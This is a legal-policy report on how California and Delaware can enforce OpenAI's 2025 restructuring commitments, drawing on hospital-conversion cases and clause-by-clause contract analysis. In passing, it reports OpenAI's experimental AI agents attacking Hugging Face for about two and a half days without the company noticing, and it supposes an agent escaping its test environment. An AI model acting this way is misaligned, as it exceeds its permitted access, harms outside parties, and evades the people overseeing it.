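Jackson won on one point. HCA had argued that a hospital "provides" a service merely by supplying the building, staff and equipment for any doctor who wants to use them. Earp ruled that HCA had to make the services actually available to patients, and wrote that HCA should have said so if it wanted a different result.

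The disputed word affects how much evidence the state needs. In December 2022, cancer doctors employed by the hospital saw 128 new patients, and a year later they saw 10. If HCA had to maintain the earlier level of service, that drop would nearly prove a breach, but if it only had to avoid ending the service, treating even a handful of patients could be enough for HCA to win. HCA makes a similar argument about complex blood cancers, pointing to at least four patients it treated, whom Jackson's office calls rare exceptions.

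The trauma promise was easier to assess because the American College of Surgeons publishes standards for trauma centers. One standard limits intensive-care units to two patients per nurse. A nurse testified that ratios of three to one were "not uncommon", while the hospital's former chief nursing officer said the unit exceeded the limit less than four times a month. Earp left it for a trial to decide whether the staffing was still "generally consistent" with the program. Jackson lost outright on a claim about gaps in ear, nose and throat surgery because his office had not identified any admissible evidence from 2023. A newspaper article that mentioned the problem was hearsay.

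HCA also used an email from the state's own review against it. While Stein was still considering the sale, Jennifer Harrod, a lawyer on his team, wrote to colleagues that Mission's board thought HCA had agreed to keep services at current levels. "That's not what the APA says," she wrote, referring to the purchase agreement. HCA argued that Stein had known about the weakness, approved the deal anyway, and should not be able to claim a stronger promise later. Jackson's office replied that Harrod had meant all the hospital's services, including those not on the list, and that HCA had not relied on an internal email.

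Earp would not decide this point without a trial, because it was unclear whether anyone had told HCA Harrod's view. But she agreed that the defense was available in principle. Although courts rarely let a company use an official's earlier conduct to block a government power, she held that the right to enforce this agreement came from the contract and was "not a governmental power". OpenAI could try the same defense if a court treated the 2025 commitments as contracts, and emails among state lawyers in 2025 could then become evidence of what vague terms meant.

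The ruling sent most of the case to trial, but no date had been set, according to McDowell News' *Judge clears path to trial against HCA*. North Carolina Health News' *7 years after Mission deal, HCA disputes state’s authority* (2026) reported that in October HCA went further and disputed the state's authority to enforce the agreement. State senator Julie Mayfield called the move "grasping at straws". The ten-year promise runs until the end of January 2029. After that, HCA may stop providing a service if it shows that the hospital lacks qualified staff to run it. A long appeal could therefore use up most of the period the state is suing to protect.

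The independent monitor has played little visible part in the lawsuit. The evidence Earp discussed came mostly from nurses, doctors, federal inspectors, an expert witness and HCA's own records. The inspectors had separate power over the hospital because it takes part in Medicare. *The murky future of Mission* (Livingston, 2026) reports that they issued four "immediate jeopardy" warnings about patient safety in five years. No comparable inspector with years of routine access oversees OpenAI's safety decisions.

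### Prospect CharterCARE

Rhode Island tried to avoid a long fight over a promise by having money set aside in advance. Prospect Medical Holdings, a for-profit chain, controlled two hospitals in the Providence area, Roger Williams and Our Lady of Fatima, through its CharterCARE business. In 2021 a private equity firm wanted to sell its majority stake in Prospect to the chain's other owners. The sale needed approval from the state's attorney general, Peter Neronha, under a hospital conversions law. He approved it only after requiring $80 million in escrow, held by a third party to back the hospitals' finances.

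Prospect still fell behind on its bills. In November 2023 Neronha asked the state's Superior Court to enforce the conditions, alleging that Prospect's failure to pay suppliers was already disrupting surgery. In June 2024 Judge Brian Stern ordered Prospect to pay about $17 million in overdue bills. The order came about seven months after the request, far faster than in the Mission case, partly because a judge can tell fairly easily whether a bill is overdue.

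Prospect filed for bankruptcy in Texas in January 2025. Bankruptcy does not stop a state from enforcing its regulatory laws, but it generally stops the state from collecting a money judgment outside the bankruptcy case. Escrow helps because the money is already outside the company's control, but it cannot keep an insolvent hospital running indefinitely, and the two hospitals still needed a new owner. OpenAI's 2025 commitments include no comparable fund.

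### UPMC's consent decree

Pennsylvania had a consent decree, which the other states lacked. A consent decree is a settlement that a court adopts as its own order, so a party that disobeys it risks punishment for contempt. State officials negotiated the decree when UPMC, a nonprofit hospital system in Pittsburgh that also sells health insurance, moved to stop treating many customers of a rival insurer, Highmark, at in-network prices. The 2014 decree protected many Highmark customers' access to UPMC until June 30, 2019.

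In February 2019, Attorney General Josh Shapiro asked the Commonwealth Court to extend the decree indefinitely, relying on a clause that let either side seek a modification in the public interest. UPMC replied that the end date was a basic part of the bargain, and the court agreed. On May 28, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court found in *Commonwealth v. UPMC* that it was unclear whether the clause allowed a change to the end date, and sent the case back for evidence of what the parties had intended. In June the Commonwealth Court found that they had not intended to allow an extension.

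Shapiro had lost the legal argument, but on June 24, six days before the decree expired, UPMC and Highmark announced a ten-year contract. The litigation and the approaching deadline had kept pressure on both companies. A decree would give Bonta and Jennings a quicker way to punish a breach than they have now, but it too would expire on the date the parties wrote into it.

### Which conditions held

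| Case | Instrument | Monitor | Money at stake | Time from breach to remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardens and Verity | Conditions on the attorney general's consent | Attorney general's office | About $21 million in added costs at Gardens; $235 million sale of two Verity hospitals | No remedy; the Gardens buyer withdrew, and the court removed conditions at Verity |
| Mission | Purchase agreement, followed by a non-objection | Independent monitor | $1.5 billion sale, with no fixed sum for a breach | None by late 2026, for alleged breaches in 2023 |
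| Prospect CharterCARE | Conditions on the attorney general's approval | State officials | $80 million escrow; about $17 million in overdue bills | About seven months from lawsuit to order |
| UPMC | Consent decree | State officials and the court | No fixed sum | No breach at issue in the 2019 ruling; new contract about four months after the request to extend |

The record is better than the lawsuits alone suggest. UPMC's decree lasted its full term. Prospect's conditions led to a court order while the hospitals were still open. At Verity, the county took over O'Connor and St. Louise as working hospitals, even though the state had lost its conditions. HCA promised not to close or sell its main Mission facilities for ten years, and the state's lawsuit does not allege that it broke that promise. The dispute is about the quality of care required at a hospital that has stayed open, which is much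 harder to write into a contract.

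## The staff, money and expertise of the two state offices

Health Forward spent more than $22 million on its case against HCA. The case was mainly about whether the company had spent money on time. Checking OpenAI's safety commitments would take harder judgments, and the job falls to state offices that spend much of their time registering charities and pursuing fundraising abuses.

### State charity regulators nationwide

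*State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (Lott, Boris and colleagues, 2016) was the first systematic study of these regulators. In 2013 and 2014, a team led by Columbia Law School and the Urban Institute reviewed the charity laws of 56 states and territories, surveyed the offices that enforce them, and interviewed officials at 39 offices. The team counted about 355 people regulating charities, including lawyers, accountants, investigators and support staff, in the 48 jurisdictions that gave staffing figures.

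More than half of those jurisdictions had the equivalent of fewer than three full-time staff, and 15 had less than one. Only nine had ten or more. A later Urban Institute analysis of the same data found that an office's staffing level was related to the scope of its outreach and enforcement.

Most of these offices probably had little reason to learn about AI. In the interviews, 62% of officials named fundraising abuses among their most common enforcement matters, and 36% named governance. Just over half of the offices trained their staff in technology, covering subjects such as databases, internet research and social media.

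The published figures are more than a decade old, and they do not show where California and Delaware stood because the researchers promised anonymity. But in July 2025, ten officials from state charity offices and the Federal Trade Commission gave a similar account in *Charitable Oversight* (Atkins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025). They wrote that more than 300,000 new charities had gained tax-exempt status from 2020 through 2023 while state resources stayed largely static. Regulators have an interest in bigger budgets, but the older survey partly supports them. It found that 53% of offices had stayed the same size since 2008, while 31% had grown and 13% had shrunk.

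### California's registry and charity lawyers

California's office is large by these standards. Its Charitable Trusts Section has a registry in Sacramento that handles filings and complaints, and a legal and audit unit in Los Angeles and San Francisco that investigates and sues. In 2017 the registry alone had more than 50 staff, according to the Nonprofit Law Blog's notes on a talk by Elizabeth Kim, then a supervising lawyer in the section.

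The workload is also large. The California attorney general's registry listed 109,287 charities and sent 78,175 delinquency notices between 2022 and 2024, according to the office's *Attorney General's Supervision of Charities, Charitable Trusts, and Professional Fundraisers*. Online fundraising has added to the work. Oakland Voices' *Nearly one in five donation platforms not in compliance with California law* (2025) reported that dozens of platforms had never registered, had let their registration lapse or had failed to file reports. Two weeks after OpenAI's restructuring closed, the attorney general's office demanded that one platform, Flipcause, shut down for withholding donations and operating without registration.

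Kim said in her 2017 talk that the section's cases came from public complaints, press reports, annual filings and notices from probate courts. The Foundation's annual filings can show what it spent, who its directors were and whether it did business with insiders, but they are unlikely to show why the company's directors released a model.

The *Department of Justice* chapter of California's 2025–26 budget has no separate line for the charity lawyers. The governor proposed about $1.32 billion and 6,185 positions for the whole department, which the attorney general runs. The charity lawyers share a $218 million program called Public Rights with colleagues who work on antitrust, civil rights, consumer protection, the environment and several other fields. The registry has its own fund of about $10.5 million, less than half of what Health Forward's case cost over several years. The fund's money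 comes from charities' fees, and *Government Code section 12587.1* provides for spending it on running the registry and putting filings online.

After the OpenAI deal, the governor proposed 6,093 positions for the department in 2026–27, 11 fewer than the revised figure for the year before, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises California's lawmakers on the budget.

Delaware has only about a million residents, and its attorney general's office also prosecutes most of the state's crimes. Jennings sought help from outside the office for the OpenAI review.

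### Outside advisers in the 2025 review

Outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis analyzed the deal for Jennings. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, one of her aims was fair treatment for the nonprofit, both financially and in its access to OpenAI's technology. Bonta also had advisers. The California memorandum refers to information that OpenAI gave to him "or his advisors" but does not name them. He relied on the deal being fair to the Foundation "from a financial point of view".

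Temporary experts suited that job because the offices had a defined question about a single transaction, OpenAI needed an answer and had good reason to cooperate, and banks routinely value companies. Judging whether OpenAI tested a model safely would require different experts, such as security engineers and machine-learning researchers, with access to OpenAI's private systems. Delaware's announcement named no technical advisers of this kind.

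### Who pays for experts now

Paragraph 20 of the California memorandum lets the California Attorney General hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review changes that require 21 days' notice, such as a sale of control of the company or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The Foundation must pay the office's actual, reasonable and direct costs, including administrative ones. The paragraph sets no dollar limit, but the costs must be necessary for the review and the office must try not to duplicate work. The office can send the bill straight to the Foundation, so it does not have to pay first.

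This is a strong term for a future restructuring because it would let the charity lawyers hire a bank and a law firm without asking lawmakers for money. The Foundation, rather than the company, would pay the bill, so it would have slightly less to spend on its mission. But even tens of millions of dollars would be tiny next to its stake in the company.

Paragraph 20 provides nothing for everyday supervision. The company's senior people must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, but the office has to pay for any expert it needs to help prepare questions, or any engineer it needs to study a safety incident or a disputed model release.

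The paragraph does not cover a decision to weaken the Safety and Security Committee. The Foundation must give advance notice of a material change to the committee's authority, but that duty comes from a different part of the memorandum and is not on the 21-day list. California therefore could not charge the Foundation for advice about whether the committee could still stop a dangerous release, although it could charge for advice about moving a headquarters to Texas.

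The state can still hire such experts with its own money. Delaware's announcement listed no reimbursement. Steward's payment to Massachusetts was broader because it went toward general monitoring.

A permanent regulator would cost more. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-032* (2026) estimates the cost of a proposed ballot initiative to create a board overseeing research charities that convert and the businesses that receive their assets. The office expected the board to cost between millions and tens of millions of dollars a year, and possibly the low hundreds of millions, with fees and penalties covering most of it. For a separate proposal, a commission to oversee public benefit AI companies, the office estimated tens of millions a year. Both figures probably overstate the cost of checking the 2025 commitments. The charity board, for instance, would also write safety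 regulations and supervise other organizations.

### Two legal teams in California

Kim signed the California memorandum. She had become head of the Charitable Trusts Section in September 2023, after ten years as one of its supervising lawyers. When Bonta's office sued OpenAI in November 2026, Kim was not among the lawyers listed on the complaint. Nicklas Akers led a different team of two supervising lawyers and five deputies. The lawsuit relied on unfair-competition and public-nuisance law rather than charity law.

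This division gives the state more lawyers. The Public Rights budget includes $51.3 million from an Unfair Competition Law Fund, nearly five times as much as the registry's fund. If OpenAI harmed the public and broke a commitment at the same time, the attorney general could choose the legal route with more staff and money.

But some of the 2025 commitments have little to do with consumers. If the company refused to give the Foundation free research support, for example, the state would most naturally sue to protect a charity, and Kim's section would probably have to bring the case. The two teams also need to share what they learn. The memorandum provides for meetings with the attorney general's office as a whole, so Akers's lawyers could presumably attend them or see the notes.

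### Elections and staff turnover

The California memorandum has no expiry date and ends only if both sides agree in writing, so its terms could outlast everyone who negotiated them. OpenAI cannot end it alone, but a later attorney general who saw little value in the terms could agree to release the company from them. A less interested successor could also leave the memorandum in place and stop using the meetings.

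Jennings ensured that she would remain Delaware's attorney general by beating two challengers in the Democratic primary in September 2026 (Curtis, 2026, *Kathy Jennings to remain as AG following Tuesday's primary*). In November her party held every statewide office (Byrne, 2026, *Delaware Democrats deliver big wins in statewide races*). Some people in the AI industry evidently care who holds the post, since a new political group linked to the industry paid for a burst of advertising during the primary (Baker, 2026, *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG*).

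In California, where the office was also on the November ballot, term limits mean that Bonta must leave by January 2031 at the latest.

The hospital cases give some reason to hope that future attorneys general will continue their predecessors' oversight, since Jackson kept Stein's lawsuit going in North Carolina and Healey's office finished Coakley's monitoring in Massachusetts. But Jackson inherited a case with a judge and a schedule, and Healey inherited a five-year program that was supposed to produce reports. A new attorney general could more easily neglect private meetings with OpenAI, because few people outside the office and the company would notice.

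Turnover among career staff could matter as much. Kim's section knows best what California asked for in 2025 and what OpenAI refused. If those staff leave, their successors will have the files but may struggle to tell why the two sides settled on a vague phrase. The Mission case depended partly on questions like that, seven years after the sale.

### Adding capacity when it is needed

The two offices arguably do not need a large permanent staff, because they can assemble one when something goes wrong. Atkins and colleagues describe a close network of state charity officials who share information, training and advice, and sometimes work together on cases involving all 50 states and the Federal Trade Commission. California and Delaware have already cooperated on the restructuring. Both can also hire outside lawyers and issue subpoenas.

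California can also add staff for a priority. In May 2026 its Department of Justice asked for $4.1 million to hire 16 temporary staff for antitrust cases, and for $8.6 million and 34 positions the next year, according to MLex's *Calif. DOJ requests $4.1m for 16 antitrust limited-term positions in 2026-27* (2026). The first-year request is about 0.3% of the department's budget. California could fund a similar team of lawyers and engineers to supervise OpenAI if an attorney general asked for one and lawmakers agreed.

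This argument is persuasive for problems that the state already knows about. Bonta's office sued about four months after OpenAI's AI agents attacked the hosting platform Hugging Face in July 2026, far faster than most of the hospital cases moved. But a bigger legal team would still need evidence that OpenAI holds. In the complaint, Bonta's lawyers accused the company of answering their subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. A coalition would also be limited, because other states did not obtain the 2025 commitments and would mostly have to rely on their own consumer laws.

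OpenAI can afford a long legal fight. It raised $122 billion in March 2026, more than 90 times the annual budget of California's entire Department of Justice. Little of that money will go to lawyers, but neither state can expect to win by outlasting the company.

The speed of OpenAI's work is a harder problem for the two offices than its wealth. The Hugging Face attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. More lawyers in Sacramento or Wilmington would not have caught it in progress. A few state engineers might have helped before the attack by asking at the quarterly meetings how OpenAI kept its experimental agents off the public internet.

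## October 2025: the legal character of the memorandum and the non-objection statement

If OpenAI breaks a commitment, an attorney general's options depend partly on the kind of document that contains it. The California memorandum and the Delaware statement contain nearly the same commitments but differ in legal form, and neither is the strongest form a state can get.

### Four instruments a state can use

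Attorneys general usually record the terms of a charity deal in one of the following ways.

| Instrument | What the company has accepted | What a breach lets the state do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare non-objection letter | Nothing; the attorney general writes that the office will not oppose the deal | Sue under general law, for example over directors' duties or consumer protection | The Mission Health letter, without the purchase agreement behind it |
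| Signed agreement | Promises to the state in return for its non-objection | Sue for breach of contract, and seek contempt penalties only if the company disobeys the resulting order | The California memorandum |
| Conditional approval under a statute | Terms attached to a consent that the law requires before closing | Sue, with whatever remedies the statute provides | California's hospital consents |
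| Consent decree | Terms that a judge has made into a court order | Return to the same court for enforcement or contempt penalties | UPMC's 2014 decree |

A consent decree is a court order, but a signed agreement with the same wording is not. To get an order enforcing the agreement, the state must show that the two sides made a contract, that the company broke it, and that an order is the right remedy. The company can contest each point and then appeal. Enforcing Health Forward's contract with HCA in Kansas City took more than seven years.

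No statute gave Bonta the power to approve the restructuring, because California's consent law covers only health facilities. He could have sought a court decree, which state lawyers often obtain uncontested by filing a complaint and an agreed settlement together. But OpenAI would have had to accept a public lawsuit and wait for a judge's signature while investors expected the deal to close. The memorandum was quicker. OpenAI gave notice of the transaction on October 10 and 13, and the deal closed on October 28.

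### Whether the memorandum is a contract

The memorandum of understanding between the California Attorney General and OpenAI looks like a binding contract. Some memorandums only describe what the two sides hope to do, but judges look at the terms rather than the title. Here, the list of commitments begins "It is therefore agreed", and in paragraph 26 the signers confirm that they have authority "to bind their respective Party to the terms of this Agreement". In exchange for OpenAI's commitments, Attorney General Bonta gave up a challenge he could have brought, which courts generally accept as consideration for a promise.

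Under paragraph 24, the San Francisco Superior Court resolves disputes and both sides consent to its jurisdiction, so the state would not first have to argue that a California court can hear a contract case against a Delaware nonprofit. The parties did not choose which state's law would apply. A San Francisco judge would probably apply California law to the contract and Delaware law to the directors' duties, which paragraph 5 describes as duties under Delaware law.

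Paragraph 25 makes the written terms the whole agreement, so the state cannot enforce any promise that an OpenAI executive may have made to Bonta's lawyers only orally. But the memorandum alone does not show everything OpenAI agreed to, because several paragraphs depend on other documents. For example, the Safety and Security Committee gets its powers from a written consent that the nonprofit's board adopted on September 15, 2024. Not For Private Gain (2026) was still asking OpenAI to publish that consent.

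Bonta entered the memorandum on behalf of the People of California, so later attorneys general can enforce it too. Under paragraph 27, a later attorney general and OpenAI could also end it by written agreement, without a hearing or a public announcement. If the memorandum were a consent decree, the two sides would normally have to ask a judge to release OpenAI from it.

### Promises, representations and conditions

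OpenAI's commitments appear under the heading "Representations." Lawyers normally use that word for a statement of fact that someone relies on when making a deal, and a false representation has different consequences from a broken promise or a failed condition. The difference would matter if, for example, OpenAI had missed the one-year deadline for having a second director who served only on the Foundation's board.

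If the commitment was a promise, OpenAI would have broken it when the year ended without an appointment, whatever the reason, and the state could have asked a court to order the appointment. If it was only a representation, the state would have had to show that it was false in October 2025. For a statement about the future, that generally means proving that OpenAI never intended to make the appointment. The state could then have sought damages or asked a court to undo the bargain. If the commitment was only a condition of Bonta's non-objection, missing the deadline would have freed the attorney general to object to the Recapitalization but would not have obliged OpenAI to appoint anyone.

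One sentence can have more than one of these effects. A court would probably treat most of the commitments as promises, because they describe what OpenAI "will" do and follow the words "It is therefore agreed". But a few describe facts, and OpenAI has a serious argument that those are not promises.

Paragraph 8 is the most important of these. Under the company's certificate of incorporation, directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues. On a literal reading, OpenAI agreed in paragraph 8 only that the certificate "contains a provision" with that rule, which it does. If the directors approved a risky model to protect revenue, they would violate the certificate, but OpenAI could reply that paragraph 8 was still true. When the coalition Not For Private Gain assessed OpenAI's compliance in September 2026, it rated the commitment "potentially noncompliant" because of the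 company's safety incidents, while acknowledging that the certificate contained the provision.

The state could reasonably respond that the memorandum's introduction records Bonta's understanding that OpenAI would implement the representations, and that he would have gained little from a rule that directors could ignore. Paragraph 5 also requires the Foundation's directors to further the mission, which arguably includes making the company follow its own certificate. Still, the drafters could have avoided the argument by having the company promise directly that its directors would follow the rule.

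The OpenAI Charter raises a similar problem. It includes a pledge to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. In paragraph 4, the company agrees only to "publish" the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". OpenAI could keep competing with such a project and still meet this commitment by leaving the Charter on its website. Not For Private Gain concluded in November 2025 that the pledge would be legally binding only if it were in the company's certificate, and it is not. Jennings's office seems to have expected more from the Charter. The coalition quotes one of her lawyers calling it "one of the key concessions that we got".

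Other commitments are clearly promises but leave OpenAI a lot of room. When the deal closed, the California Attorney General announced "a commitment that OpenAI will remain right here in California". Paragraph 1 makes that commitment subject to the Foundation board's ability to advance the mission and to both boards' duties under Delaware law. If the directors decided that the mission required a move to Texas, they could argue that moving didn't break the commitment. In paragraph 15, OpenAI promises that most of the company's directors will have no relationship that could compromise their judgment, but the company's board decides which relationships count. In paragraph 12, OpenAI promises to "continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to teenagers, and almost any measure would satisfy that.

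### When California could object again

Bonta agreed in paragraph 22 not to object. He relied on OpenAI's information and representations, and his agreement also depended on the Foundation's board approving the deal, OpenAI having omitted no material facts, and nothing changing so much that OpenAI would have to update its information.

The paragraph gives no end date for the condition about changes. If the condition lasted indefinitely, almost any large development at OpenAI would allow the state to object, including OpenAI's $122 billion fundraising in March 2026. The non-objection would then have been worth little to OpenAI, so a court would probably hold that the condition ended at closing.

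The condition about missing facts could matter for much longer, because evidence that OpenAI omitted something from its 2025 disclosures might emerge years later. If OpenAI had withheld a revenue forecast that made the Foundation's 26% stake look far too small, for instance, an attorney general could argue that the agreement not to object had never taken effect. Similarly, a false assurance that OpenAI gave the state in a meeting during the review could undermine the non-objection, even though paragraph 25 prevents the state from enforcing that assurance as a promise.

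If OpenAI made a promise honestly and broke it later, such as a promise to publish an annual report, it misled nobody in 2025, and the natural claim is for the report itself. A serious enough breach might also free the attorney general to object, since one side's major breach of a contract can release the other from its remaining duties. But the deal would have closed long before, and the attorney general would need a judge willing to disturb it.

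Paragraph 28 helps the state prove reliance, because it records that Bonta relied solely on OpenAI's information and that OpenAI had asserted this information was accurate in all material respects. But Bonta also confirmed in that paragraph that he was "unaware of any facts contrary" to what OpenAI had represented. That statement would strengthen a defense like HCA's in the Mission case if emails showed that Bonta's lawyers knew of a problem in October 2025.

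The same paragraph reserves all of the attorney general's rights and waives none, which seems to conflict with paragraph 22, where Bonta gave up a right. The two are consistent if he gave up only his right to object to the Recapitalization as OpenAI had described it. Paragraph 23 supports this reading by providing that the memorandum does not determine either side's rights in any other transaction or lawsuit.

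An attorney general can therefore investigate OpenAI's later conduct, or sue over it under other laws, without first being released from the memorandum. California Attorney General Bonta announced such a suit in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accusing OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

Paragraph 23 also protects OpenAI. Although OpenAI accepted in paragraph 6 that the nonprofit operates and holds charitable assets in California, it could argue in a different lawsuit that it had kept its right to dispute how far California's authority extends.

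### Who has to keep the promises

Many of the commitments, such as the annual report and the free support for the Foundation, require the company to act, but nobody signed the memorandum on the company's behalf. The only parties are the attorney general and OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit that is now the Foundation. Renny Hwang, a deputy general counsel at OpenAI OpCo, an operating subsidiary, signed for the nonprofit. The company may not have signed because OpenAI didn't file the company's certificate of incorporation until October 28, the day after the date on the memorandum.

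A contract generally binds only its parties. The company could therefore argue that it owes California nothing under the memorandum, citing paragraph 23, under which the terms apply "only to the Parties".

California could point to the memorandum's opening sentence, which defines "OpenAI" as the nonprofit "together with its subsidiaries". This works only if the company counts as a subsidiary, a word the memorandum does not define. The Foundation appoints the company's whole board, but at closing it owned only 26% of the ordinary stock. California could also argue that the company cannot reject the terms of the bargain after accepting its main benefit, a restructuring that neither state opposed in court.

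Suing the Foundation would be safer. Someone who promises that another person will do something is normally liable if that person does not do it, so the Foundation would be in breach if the company published no annual report. The Foundation could respond by replacing the company's directors, but it no longer manages the business and on most matters cannot order the company to act. A judge might have to order the Foundation's directors to discipline a company board on which most of them also sit. Damages would be a poor remedy too, because the Foundation would pay them with money meant for charity.

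The drafters partly dealt with this problem by requiring two contracts between the company and the Foundation. One gives the Safety and Security Committee an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, and the other covers free support for the Foundation. The company clearly has duties under both. But OpenAI has published neither contract, so outsiders cannot tell whether an attorney general could enforce them directly. If not, the state would have to sue the Foundation or its directors for failing to enforce them.

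Who signed does not matter when the state sues under general law, as the California Attorney General did in November 2026, because unfair-competition and nuisance law can apply to a business that has never signed anything.

The memorandum also has no clause covering a future buyer of OpenAI's business, so a buyer could more easily argue that the memorandum doesn't bind it than Santa Clara County could argue against Verity's conditions.

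### What the memorandum leaves out

A court can enforce a contract without the following terms, but their absence affects how long enforcement takes, how much it costs, and how easily the state can find a breach.

- There are no penalties. HCA's contract in Kansas City set the cost of missing its spending target. California would have to persuade a judge to put a price on a skipped safety review, or ask for an order instead.
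- There is no monitor. The attorney general's staff have to check compliance themselves, with whatever OpenAI tells them.
- There is no general right to inspect. The attorney general can request information about changes that require 21 days' notice, but the memorandum does not let state staff search OpenAI's records or interview its engineers whenever they want. For that they would need a subpoena or OpenAI's cooperation.
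- There is no cure period, a set time for correcting a breach before the other side can sue. This slightly favors the state, which avoids a delay like Stein's 40-day wait in North Carolina.
- There is no provision for the cost of enforcement. The Foundation pays for experts who review major changes, but has not agreed to pay the state's lawyers if they sue over a breach. In American courts each side normally pays its own, so California would need a statute that shifts the cost.

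### The Delaware statement

People have described Jennings's document in ways that imply different legal effects. The Delaware Office of the Governor's *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI* (2025) called the outcome a settlement. LAist's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* reported that both attorneys general had "signed agreements" with OpenAI. Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, wrote that Delaware had approved the restructuring. A settlement would mean that OpenAI made promises Delaware can enforce, while an approval would mean that OpenAI needed the state's permission. Jennings's own title, Statement of No Objection, doesn't imply either a settlement or an approval.

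Tyler Whitmer, a litigator and one of the leaders of Not For Private Gain, compared the two documents in *OpenAI*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode, a week after the restructuring closed. He called California's "an actual memorandum of understanding that's signed by both parties" and described Delaware's as a statement that Jennings would not object if OpenAI did certain things. He also recalled that her non-objection depended on her financial advisers finding the deal fair to the nonprofit.

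The terms of the two documents differ little. Not For Private Gain's comparison matches paragraphs 1 to 19 of Delaware's statement with 19 of the first 21 paragraphs of California's memorandum. The other two are California's terms on the headquarters and on charitable assets in the state. Both documents let the attorney general hire experts at the Foundation's expense, though Delaware's announcement did not mention this. The rule about considering only the mission is worded almost identically in both, so OpenAI could make its argument about paragraph 8 in Delaware too.

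According to the Delaware Department of Justice, Jennings secured the commitments "as a condition to issuing" her statement. This could be read as a contract. OpenAI agreed to the terms during the negotiations, Jennings wrote them down, and OpenAI took the benefit by closing the deal. A contract doesn't require both sides to sign the same document, and letters or emails in which OpenAI accepted the terms might be enough.

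OpenAI could answer that the commitments are only conditions. Jennings could then object if OpenAI failed to meet one, but she could not use the statement to make OpenAI meet it. However, courts sometimes enforce a promise without a contract when someone reasonably relied on it and would otherwise suffer an injustice. Jennings would have a plausible claim of this kind, because she gave up her chance to sue before closing in reliance on OpenAI's assurances.

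Jennings also depends less on her document than Bonta does on his, because her authority over the Foundation's directors is better established. She could use the statement as evidence in a case about the directors' duties. If they told her in 2025 that the safety committee could halt a release, and then let the company ignore the committee, they would struggle to explain how they had been loyal to the mission. Her investigative powers do not depend on the statement either. By November 2026, her office had served a subpoena on OpenAI, as Baker reported.

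California has the clearer contract but less settled authority over a Delaware nonprofit, so the two offices may be more effective together than alone. If OpenAI disputed Bonta's power over the Foundation's directors, for example, Jennings could bring that part of the case in Delaware while Bonta sued under the memorandum in San Francisco.

### Loopholes and directors' duties

Many of the deal's critics worried more about the people who would carry it out than about its wording. LAist spoke to members of Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits that wanted OpenAI's assets to go to an independent charity, as Blue Cross's assets had. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation complained of "a bazillion conflicts of interest". Another member, Orson Aguilar, thought the business still influenced the nonprofit that was supposed to oversee it. Steven Adler, who used to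 lead a product safety team at OpenAI, said the safety committee needed more independence.

These objections are strongest where the memorandum relies on the boards' judgment. For instance, the Foundation's final say over free support will help only if its directors are willing to ask for that support.

Whitmer was more optimistic about the legal powers, although he called the result "a bad deal compared to what OpenAI should have been". On 80,000 Hours, he described the commitments as "additional hooks" for the attorneys general, on top of their existing authority over the Foundation. He argued that this authority covers safety decisions, and Not For Private Gain gave the example of a committee that, for commercial reasons, failed to stop a dangerous release.

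According to the episode's summary, investors who together own at least 2% of the company could also sue on its behalf if its directors ignored the rule on safety decisions, because that rule is in the company's certificate. The Foundation owns far more than 2%, but its board overlaps with the company's and is unlikely to sue. Other investors have little reason to complain that the company put profit ahead of safety.

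Critics and supporters share some views of OpenAI's legal duties. *OpenAI Report Card*, which judges OpenAI harshly, accepts that "the agreement and the law require" OpenAI to put the mission ahead of profits. It argues, however, that nobody could realistically have expected OpenAI to do so with this structure.

The directors' duties are broad enough to cover decisions that nobody foresaw in 2025. But courts usually defer to directors who act honestly and take reasonable care, so a state needs strong evidence that they did not. The memorandum helps a state most where it replaces the directors' judgment with something a court can easily check, such as a deadline for appointing a director or 21 days' notice of a major change. It lets the safety committee halt a model but does not specify when the committee must do so. An attorney general who thought the committee should have stopped a release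 would therefore have to prove that its members had been disloyal or careless.

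## October 2025: what OpenAI must tell the attorneys general

An attorney general who suspected that the safety committee had been careless would first have to find out what its members knew when they allowed a release. Outside a formal investigation, state staff depend on what OpenAI sends them or publishes. The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed sets out several duties to disclose information. These are strict for changes to the corporate structure but much looser for safety.

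### The annual report and the private meetings

Under paragraph 17, the company must publish, at least once a year, reports that "demonstrate its progress toward its mission". The reports must be "fully public", so the state reads the same text as everyone else. The paragraph does not require an outside auditor or list any topics to cover, so a report on ChatGPT's uses in medicine and education would arguably satisfy it without mentioning any safety incidents.

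In September 2026, the Not For Private Gain coalition suggested eight topics for the first report, including when the safety committee had used its powers, how it had learned of incidents, and what staff and money it had. OpenAI is not required to follow the list. The coalition put the report's due date in late October 2026, a year after the closing, but OpenAI could argue that any date in 2026 would be acceptable.

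Under paragraph 18, members of the Foundation board's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet privately with the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior people from the company every quarter, or more often "as needed". OpenAI must agree on an agenda beforehand and provide "timely information about its operations and progress towards its mission". Delaware has the same arrangement, according to Obsolete, a newsletter on the AI industry.

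These meetings could be valuable because "operations" is a broad word. California's lawyers could ask how many releases the Safety and Security Committee had delayed since the last meeting, and OpenAI would struggle to argue that the question was outside the meeting's scope. But nobody at the meetings speaks under oath, and OpenAI does not have to bring documents. The memorandum also requires a different committee to attend, not the Safety and Security Committee, although the office could ask for the safety committee's members.

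The quarterly schedule is poorly suited to emergencies. If an AI agent escaped its test environment the day after a meeting, paragraph 18 would not clearly require OpenAI to report it for almost three months. The office can call an extra meeting at any time, but it would first need to know that something had happened.

### Notice of major changes

Paragraph 19 is much more exact. The Foundation must give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of the following:

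- a change of control of the company
- a change to the mission in the company's charter
- a charter amendment that would end the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors, or otherwise materially reduce the rights of the Class N shares
- a move of either headquarters out of California

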